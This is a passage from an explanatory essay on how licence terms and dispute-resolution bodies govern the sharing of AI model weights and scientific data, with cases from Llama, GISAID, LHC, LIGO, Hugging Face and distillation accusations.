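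By May 2025 the share of restricted models had fallen to 12.1 per cent, while 61.5 per cent had traditional open-source licences, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025). The number of restricted models still roughly doubled, from about 42,000 to nearly 80,000, but permissive licences spread faster. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), which uses somewhat different categories, puts the share of AI-specific licences at 19 per cent in April 2025.

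The restrictions mostly disappear when programmers build a model into an application. In 2025 Jewitt and colleagues found that only 0.4 per cent of the software projects using models with AI-specific licences had such a licence themselves. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used a different sample, found 4.2 per cent. StarCoder, a programming model from a successor project to BigScience, has a behavioural-use licence, but 314 of the 321 StarCoder applications with a known licence had dropped it.

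These figures measure labels, and an application without the right label may be harmless. Many applications also don't contain the weights. They download the model to the user's computer from Hugging Face, where the original licence is still displayed. But someone who sees only the application gets no warning that some uses are prohibited.

Carelessness probably explains much of this. Jewitt and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which over 96 per cent of the models and datasets labelled with permissive licences lacked the full licence text that those licences require. Including the text is easy, so people who leave it out are probably not thinking about licences at all.

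Misuse is harder to detect than a missing label. A scanner can identify which model a program uses, but usually not whether someone is using the program to harass people. McDuff and colleagues say that tools for detecting misuse are "severely lacking", and suggest public complaint systems and hidden marks that would help trace a text or a model to its source.

### Whether copyright protects weights

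Contractor, McDuff and colleagues proposed behavioural use licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) as a way to make conditions on AI "legally enforceable". Henderson and Lemley doubt that such conditions are enforceable in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024).

A copyright licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, such as copying a book. The owner can attach conditions and sue people who ignore them. But if nobody owns the copyright in a model's weights, people don't need a licence to copy them, and its conditions are hard to enforce.

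US copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the Copyright Office took the view that someone who types a prompt into an image generator is usually not the author of the picture, because the machine works out the details. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training, because engineers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the weights. Weights also work as a procedure for turning an input into an output, and copyright does not cover procedures.

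Henderson and Lemley consider several ways a developer might still rely on copyright. Courts protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that people can't easily read. But a programmer wrote the code it was compiled from, whereas nobody wrote the weights. A developer might instead claim that the weights are a compilation of its training data, but it usually does not own those data, and collecting everything available on the internet involves little creative choice. The developer would also be admitting that its model contains other people's work, which AI companies deny in court. The software that runs a model probably does have copyright, but users can switch to other software.

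A developer can still rely on contract law. US courts usually enforce terms that people click to accept, as they must to download Llama from Meta. But people often post copies elsewhere, and anyone who downloads those copies hasn't agreed to the terms, which is the same problem HapMap had. Some US courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright law leaves free to copy.

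European law may offer more protection. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that weights could qualify for the EU's database right, which rewards investment and does not require creativity. But that right mainly covers European producers, so it would do little for Meta or DeepSeek. It also applies only to collections of independent items, which weights may not be, since a single weight means almost nothing without the others.

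Supporters of these licences can also reply that no court has settled the question. In March 2025 a US appeals court confirmed that copyright needs a human author, but the case was about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. Engineers make many choices when they train a model, and a court might decide that these choices amount to human authorship. Until a court rules, a cautious company will probably follow the terms. The RAIL Initiative hopes for this deterrent effect, which works best on companies with a lot to lose.

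Developers have been reluctant to test the law. In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms. Meta also stopped sending takedown notices for the leaked LLaMA weights after people began to contest the notices.

### Llama in Chinese military research

Meta's ban on military use of its Llama models publicly failed in 2024. That June, Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work that they had built on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Some of the researchers worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. Reuters reported on the paper in November.

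Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and against its policy. It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered given how much China was spending on AI. It announced no legal action. A few days later, Meta said it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama, as an exception to the same policy.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the case as evidence that such licences are hard to enforce. Meta would have had little hope of successfully suing institutes of a foreign army. The breach came to light only because the researchers named Llama in their paper. The harm was probably small, since the model was weak and ChatBIT may never have gone into service.

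For a while, the ban probably restrained American defence contractors, whom Meta was not worried about, more than it restrained the Chinese army. The contractors have lawyers and want to protect their reputations, and Meta evidently thought they needed explicit permission.

### Which terms changed behaviour

NIH's contract has the best record, with very few known violations. Its wording alone can't explain this, since HapMap's users also promised not to pass data to outsiders. The main difference is that NIH knows who its users are, and their universities will want more data in the future.

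An institution's signature on terms of use is not enough if the institution no longer needs anything from the data provider. Hundreds of institutions whose contracts with UK Biobank have ended still haven't confirmed that they deleted its data.

Companies show the same pattern with Llama's licence, which required the names of adapted models to begin with "Llama". Nvidia, which sells Meta large numbers of chips, followed the rule with Llama-3.1-Nemotron, but DeepSeek broke it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Anyone can check this rule by reading a model's name, yet Meta does not seem to have taken any public action against DeepSeek.

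An institution can sometimes block access to a model without relying on its licence. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a chatbot trained on posts from a notoriously racist section of 4chan. The underlying model had a permissive licence that put no restrictions on use, but Hugging Face could block the downloads because it controlled the website.

Public law has also done more than licences to curb fake nude images of real people. Stable Diffusion's terms forbid harassment, but Henderson and Lemley found no private lawsuits against the many people who used the model to make such images. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that produced them, under state and federal law. By mid-2025 the city reported that ten of the sites had gone offline or were no longer available in California. Henderson and Lemley would rather legislators banned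 harmful uses than left them to companies' terms.

California has combined the two approaches. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers of certain AI systems to put hidden labels in the content those systems generate, and to make licensees keep that feature working. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The state can therefore help enforce the licence term, but it still has to find those who break it.

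The wording of the terms still matters to people who intend to obey them. The researcher on BLOOM's feedback page learned from it which work was off limits, and a company's lawyers use it to work out what to avoid. Developers can influence everyone else only while those users depend on them for something, such as technical support, early access to the next model or a place on a hosting service. Someone who has downloaded the weights and needs nothing more can ignore the terms, however well they are written.

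## Who settles disputes, and with what sanctions

Someone has to decide whether a user has broken the terms and what should happen next. In the sciences, the decision-maker has been a funder, a journal, a board of the researchers' own institutes or, for the largest collection of virus genomes, the organisation that runs the collection.

### A withdrawn paper and NIH's penalties

At the end of August 2009, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published online a paper by a Yale University group on the genetics of addiction. The group had used data from dbGaP, and the scientists who collected those data still had a few weeks of their publication moratorium left. The Yale group withdrew the paper in September.

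The case was easy to judge because the group had accepted terms that included the moratorium's end date, so nobody had to show that the science was wrong. Withdrawal was a fitting penalty because it is embarrassing and deprives authors of the credit they hoped to gain by publishing early. It could not completely undo the breach, since anyone interested had already had a chance to read the results.

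The 38 known violations of NIH's database rules up to July 2018 average three or four a year. NIH can cut off violators' access, and it publishes counts and short summaries of what went wrong, so other users can see what it treats as a violation. NIH runs the database, so it is not a fully independent judge. But the officials who decide don't compete with the accused researcher to publish papers, and they have no obvious reason to favour the scientists who supplied the data.

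### How the LHC collaborations settle arguments

Each LHC experiment has a collaboration board with a representative from every member institute. The board sets the rules for authorship, which new members usually earn by spending about a year on shared work such as maintaining the detector. The collaboration uses a separate review to decide what to publish. A small team writes up an analysis, reviewers who did not work on it question the team, and then all members can comment on the draft. If the paper passes, the collaboration publishes it under everyone's name.

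In April 2011, an anonymous commenter on a physics blog posted the summary of a leaked internal note by four ATLAS physicists, who thought they might have seen the Higgs boson. ATLAS replied that the note had not been through its review, and within weeks its official analysis, with more data, found no such signal. Physicists discovered the Higgs the following year at a different mass. ATLAS never had to punish the four physicists to settle the matter, because other physicists do not treat a result as the collaboration's until the collaboration has approved it.

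The boards faced a harder dispute after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Some members refused to appear on papers beside Russian institutes, several of whose leaders had publicly backed the war. Others did not want to strip Russian colleagues of credit for years of work. The four experiments kept posting papers online but stopped publishing them in journals with full author lists, and by early 2023 more than 200 papers were waiting. Publication resumed after the boards agreed to a compromise, which listed the Russian scientists by name but replaced the names of their institutes with a general phrase about institutes that have an agreement with CERN.

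That took about a year, which is slow for a dispute about a list of names. It worked because nobody could get what they wanted by leaving. A physicist who leaves ATLAS loses access to the detector and the unreleased data, as well as a place on all future papers, but the boards can't impose those losses on outsiders.

### Outsiders challenge LIGO's first detection

LIGO's two detectors are about 3,000 kilometres apart. In September 2015 both recorded a gravitational wave from merging black holes, with a delay of 7 milliseconds between them. Noise at the two sites should be unrelated, so once physicists subtract the wave from both recordings, what remains should not match. In June 2017 five physicists in Copenhagen reported that it did match, with the same 7-millisecond delay. They used recordings LIGO had made public. If they were right, LIGO had misunderstood its noise and perhaps its discovery.

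Ian Harry, a LIGO member, posted a reply within a week, with the code he had used. He could not reproduce the main result and thought the group had mishandled a step that separates a recording into its frequencies. The argument resumed in late 2018 after a *New Scientist* cover story. LIGO members acknowledged that they had adjusted the curve in one graph of the discovery paper partly by eye, to illustrate the signal, and the paper had not said so. A team that included Duncan Brown, who had left LIGO, then found that the matching remainder came from subtracting this illustrative curve and disappeared when they subtracted a properly fitted signal.

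The Copenhagen group published another paper defending its view in 2019. Nobody had the authority to rule against it, and nobody was punished. Most physicists were satisfied anyway, partly because a separate group in Princeton had searched the public recordings with its own software and found the same event. Open data could settle the dispute for most physicists because it was about a fact that any competent outsider could check. Open data would not have helped settle the dispute over the Russian author lists.

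### GISAID's access agreement

GISAID is a non-profit database where laboratories share genomes of influenza, the COVID-19 virus and other germs. It opened in 2008, after Indonesia and other countries complained that drug companies were using their virus samples to make vaccines that poorer countries could not afford. As an example of what GISAID achieved, UCSC Genomics Institute's *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data* reports that in March 2013 China published genomes of a new bird flu there the same day it told the World Health Organization about the first three human cases.

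Countries trust GISAID because of its access agreement. Users must give their real identity, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, and make a reasonable effort to collaborate with them. Users may share the data only with people who have accepted the same agreement. These duties have no end date, unlike a publication moratorium, so a laboratory that uploaded a genome in 2020 can still complain about how someone uses it today.

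Under the agreement, GISAID both held the data and judged whether users had followed its rules. *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* (Wadman, 2021) reports that about a dozen scientists described problems during the pandemic, such as unclear rules, unexplained interruptions and letters from lawyers. Some were afraid to criticise GISAID openly in case they lost access.

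They had good reason to be careful. According to GISAID (2026), the average country shares 90 per cent of its COVID-19 virus genomes only through GISAID, so a scientist who loses access can't simply use another database.

### The suspensions of March 2023

In early March 2023, Florence Débarre, a French evolutionary biologist, noticed new records on GISAID. Chinese government scientists had uploaded genetic data from swabs taken in early 2020 at the Wuhan market where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. Débarre and an international group of colleagues downloaded the data, which showed raccoon dog DNA in samples that also contained the virus. The records then disappeared from view. GISAID's *Data availability, 21 March 2023* (2023) explains that contributors often update their records, which makes them temporarily invisible.

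The group put a report online on 20 March. Almost at once, GISAID (2023) emailed the authors to say it had suspended their accounts while it investigated complaints about their use of the data. It lifted the suspensions within about a day, after the authors replied, and called this a "show of goodwill" (Science Chronicle, *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report on the origin*, 2025), but the investigation stayed open.

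Kopp and Corin report that the international group said it had tried to collaborate, while the Chinese scientists told GISAID that the group had only announced that it would publish. It was also unclear whether an online report accompanied by interviews counted as a publication. A good judge would have gathered the messages, answered both questions and explained the answers. GISAID instead commented publicly while its investigation was still open, writing that those who generate data know them best and warning against "premature" discussion in the media. It does not seem to have published a finding, and the Chinese team's paper came out in *Nature* in April.

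In a statement that month, GISAID said it suspends access only in rare cases, when it cannot limit the damage from a breach or reach the people involved. That is hard to reconcile with suspending a group that answered within a day. GISAID also admitted that its governance had not kept up with its growth during the pandemic.

### Science's investigation and the Compliance Board

Later in April 2023, *Science* published an investigation by Martin Enserink and Jon Cohen, who reported that GISAID's founder and president, Peter Bogner, had for years also dealt with people under the invented name Steven Meyers. Scientists described the access rules as confusing and arbitrary. One group, led by Kristian Andersen in California, had lost access that February after suggesting in a paper that the first public genome of the COVID-19 virus had not appeared on GISAID. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health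 law, told the South China Morning Post (2023) that it was hard to trust an organisation that was "secretive and punitive". An international registry of databases stopped listing GISAID as open access, and some of GISAID's funders complained publicly about its lack of transparency.

GISAID now has a Compliance Board to review such cases. GISAID's *Governance & Expertise* names three members: Francis Gurry, who used to run the UN's intellectual property agency; Jörg Paura, a retired German lawyer; and Agus Purwadianto, a former Indonesian health official. This is an improvement on unnamed staff, but the board reviews compliance decisions only "where appropriate", so users have no clear right to a hearing. Paura also sits with Bogner on the executive board of the association that runs GISAID, so one of GISAID's own directors would help judge a user's appeal against it.

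### Four data feeds cut off

The new system's main test came when GISAID stopped supplying data to several public websites that tracked COVID-19 variants. These sites depended on feeds, which were files that GISAID updated for them automatically under separate agreements. *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) gives GISAID's account of four cases.

In one dispute, GISAID accused an evolutionary biologist of giving login details and data to people who had not accepted its terms. The best-documented case concerns Outbreak.info, a site that showed how common each variant was. In letters published with the names removed (GISAID 2026), GISAID accused the site's developer of leaving it out of date for as long as 46 days, despite a promise to update it daily. GISAID ended the site's data feed in February 2025 without a warning period. The developer appealed in April,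 blaming staff changes and technical work. The Compliance Board upheld the decision, noting that he had never told GISAID about the problems. He had plainly broken his promise, but the penalty made little sense for the public because the site could not be updated without the feed.

GISAID had a stronger complaint against CoV-Spectrum, a Swiss site that had promised to show only totals and averages. In a December 2025 letter, GISAID (2026) wrote that anyone could use an access key published by the site to retrieve the mutations in more than 17 million genomes. A genome can be rebuilt from a list of its mutations because they are its differences from a known reference genome. GISAID attached worked examples and pointed out that it had refused permission for such a service in 2023. The site had stated that bulk downloads of sequence data were never possible. On this evidence, GISAID seems to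 have had the better case, though the site's data had stopped updating about two months before the letter.

GISAID's decision to cut off Nextstrain is the hardest to defend. Nextstrain, a site that draws family trees of viruses, had used a GISAID feed since January 2020. Its founders, Bedford and Neher, report in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025) that GISAID ended the feed on 1 October 2025 because too few people were downloading a data package that Nextstrain prepared from it. GISAID counted 88 downloads in seven months, but the package was only a by-product, and the site had more than 71,000 page views over the same period.

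GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software and send back the finished trees. Bedford and Neher thought this unworkable, because they change the software constantly and want to keep their analyses separate from other people's. GISAID says Bedford accepted the offer by email and never followed up. The emails released by GISAID (2026) also show him apologising for forgetting a message from January 2023, apparently from GISAID's lawyer. But according to the exchange that Bedford and Neher published, GISAID also failed to answer when Nextstrain asked how an outside site could apply for a feed.

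All four users could still log in like anyone else, as GISAID stresses. Ordinary access lets them do their own research, but not run a public site from a daily feed. None of the four disputes seems to have ended in agreement. By February 2026, Bedford and Neher assumed that the feed would not return (*Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, 2026). They had joined the people behind the other sites, and members of a British sequencing consortium, in a public rebuttal. Nextstrain still updates a tree every week from fully open databases, but many countries contribute little to them.

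### Pathoplexus

Scientists who dislike GISAID's terms can now use a small alternative, Pathoplexus, a non-profit database that opened in August 2024. It lets laboratories release genomes openly or restrict their use for up to a year. During the restriction, others can see and analyse the genomes but need permission to make them the focus of a paper. When the restriction ends, the genomes go into the public databases.

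This removes much of what GISAID has to judge. A dispute over restricted data can last only as long as the restriction, and after a year nobody has to decide whether a user tried hard enough to collaborate. Pathoplexus began with a few viruses, such as Ebola and West Nile, and has not had to handle a dispute as bitter as the one over the Wuhan data. Several of its founders had built tools on GISAID's data, which gave them their own reasons to want a rival. Pathoplexus also gives up the lasting control that persuaded some countries to share their data. These issues also matter to governments, which are negotiating how to share virus data under the WHO's pandemic agreement. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* argues that the plan depends on a database people can trust.

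### Hosting sites as judges of AI models

The websites that host weights are the nearest thing AI has to GISAID. Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, the chatbot trained on racist posts, after public complaints. Its maker, Yannic Kilcher, had let it post tens of thousands of messages on 4chan without telling the site's users. Hugging Face had no settled procedure for such a case, and its staff argued over what to do. The company first limited access to the model and then stopped downloads. Kilcher disputed that he had done any harm.

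When one site bans a model, users can upload it to another. In May 2025, under pressure from the companies that process its card payments, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Users had made many of these models to produce sexual images. By July, the news site 404 Media had found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The payment companies had a sanction that Civitai cared about, but nobody had asked them to judge disputes, and the people in the images had no way to bring a case to them.

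Owners of leaked weights sometimes don't want them taken down. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted the weights of a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. He did not have the files removed, but commented on the page that the user might consider giving credit.

### Credit for Kimi and MiniCPM

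The best-known dispute over open weights in 2026 was also about credit. On 19 March the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for writing software. A developer soon found evidence that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026). Cursor confirmed this. One of its executives said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

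Moonshot's licence seemed to require more than that. The version written for Kimi K2 required any product earning over $20 million a month to display the model's name prominently, as Willison (2026) recalls in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Cursor was earning far more, but Moonshot closed the matter the day after the launch by congratulating Cursor. Moonshot explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership". That agreement may have replaced the public licence or added to it. Outsiders haven't seen it, so they can't tell whether Cursor broke any term. Cursor suffered a few days of embarrassment, and its next model, Composer 2.5, was also based on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

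A similar dispute in 2024 had a clearer outcome. Three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that interprets images. Users noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM, an open model from Tsinghua University and a Beijing start-up. MiniCPM's makers had trained it to read ancient Chinese writing on bamboo strips, using images they had never published. Llama3-V could read the strips too, and made the same mistakes. Within days the two students apologised and the team withdrew the model.

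As with LIGO, outsiders could test the claim themselves, because both sets of weights were public. The students also cared about their reputations. In a survey cited by Joly and colleagues, 92 per cent of researchers said it was important for users of their data to acknowledge the source. Someone who wants a career in the field therefore has good reason to acknowledge sources, even with no judge to enforce it.

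### Distillation, with no shared forum

Accusations of distillation are much harder to settle, because the evidence is private. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, in violation of OpenAI's terms. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It accused Alibaba of distillation four months later.

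Anthropic was the complainant and main witness in these cases. It also decided the penalty, which was to close the accounts and block similar ones. It may well be right, since it can see its own traffic and 16 million exchanges are hard to explain as ordinary curiosity. But its evidence is customer records that it can't simply publish, and it competes with the companies it accuses. An American court could hear a claim for breach of contract but would have trouble enforcing a judgment in China.

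A journal has come closest to providing a neutral forum. Before *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model in September 2025, referees questioned the company about its training data. DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had trained on web pages that may have included some AI-written text. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure but found the answer plausible because other groups had got good results with similar methods. The review was not a formal hearing, and nobody could inspect OpenAI's records, but outside referees got DeepSeek to answer the accusation on the record because the company wanted its paper published.

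### Who could judge disputes over weights

The systems that worked best had written rules, a penalty the offender cared about, and a named judge who was at least partly independent of whoever owned the data. GISAID shows why independence matters. It had written rules, a severe penalty and, by 2025, named judges, yet the users who lost still did not accept its decisions as fair. The LIGO and Llama3-V cases were resolved without a judge, but only because anyone could check the facts.

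For weights, different institutions could supply different parts of such a system.

| | Judge and procedure | Sanction | Independence from the weights' owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting site | Staff applying a content policy, possibly with an appeal | Removing a model or closing an account; weak once copies exist elsewhere | Partial, because it wants popular developers to use the site |
| Funder | Grant officials applying the grant's terms | Withholding money; strong for universities, weak for rich companies | Good, unless it paid for the disputed model |
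| Journal | Editors and referees, with established rules for corrections | Refusing or retracting a paper | Good, but it covers only people who want to publish |
| Government | Courts or a regulator applying the law | Fines, orders and trade restrictions | Good at home, doubtful when a foreign rival is accused |

Hugging Face is the most obvious candidate to settle ordinary disputes over credit and licences, because it distributes most open weights. But its investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia, which also publish open models, so a developer in a dispute with one of them might want someone else to decide.

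Internet domain names are already governed by a system that does that. Since 1999, anyone who registers an address ending in .com has had to accept outside arbitration if a trademark owner complains. The trademark owner chooses an approved arbitration body, which appoints an expert to read both sides' written arguments. The expert can order the registrar to cancel or transfer the address, and the loser can still go to court. The UN agency that Gurry used to run handles about 6,000 such cases a year. A hosting site could require everyone who uploads a model to accept similar arbitration. The arbitrator could then order a missing credit restored or a page taken down, which would settle most disputes like the one over Llama3-V.
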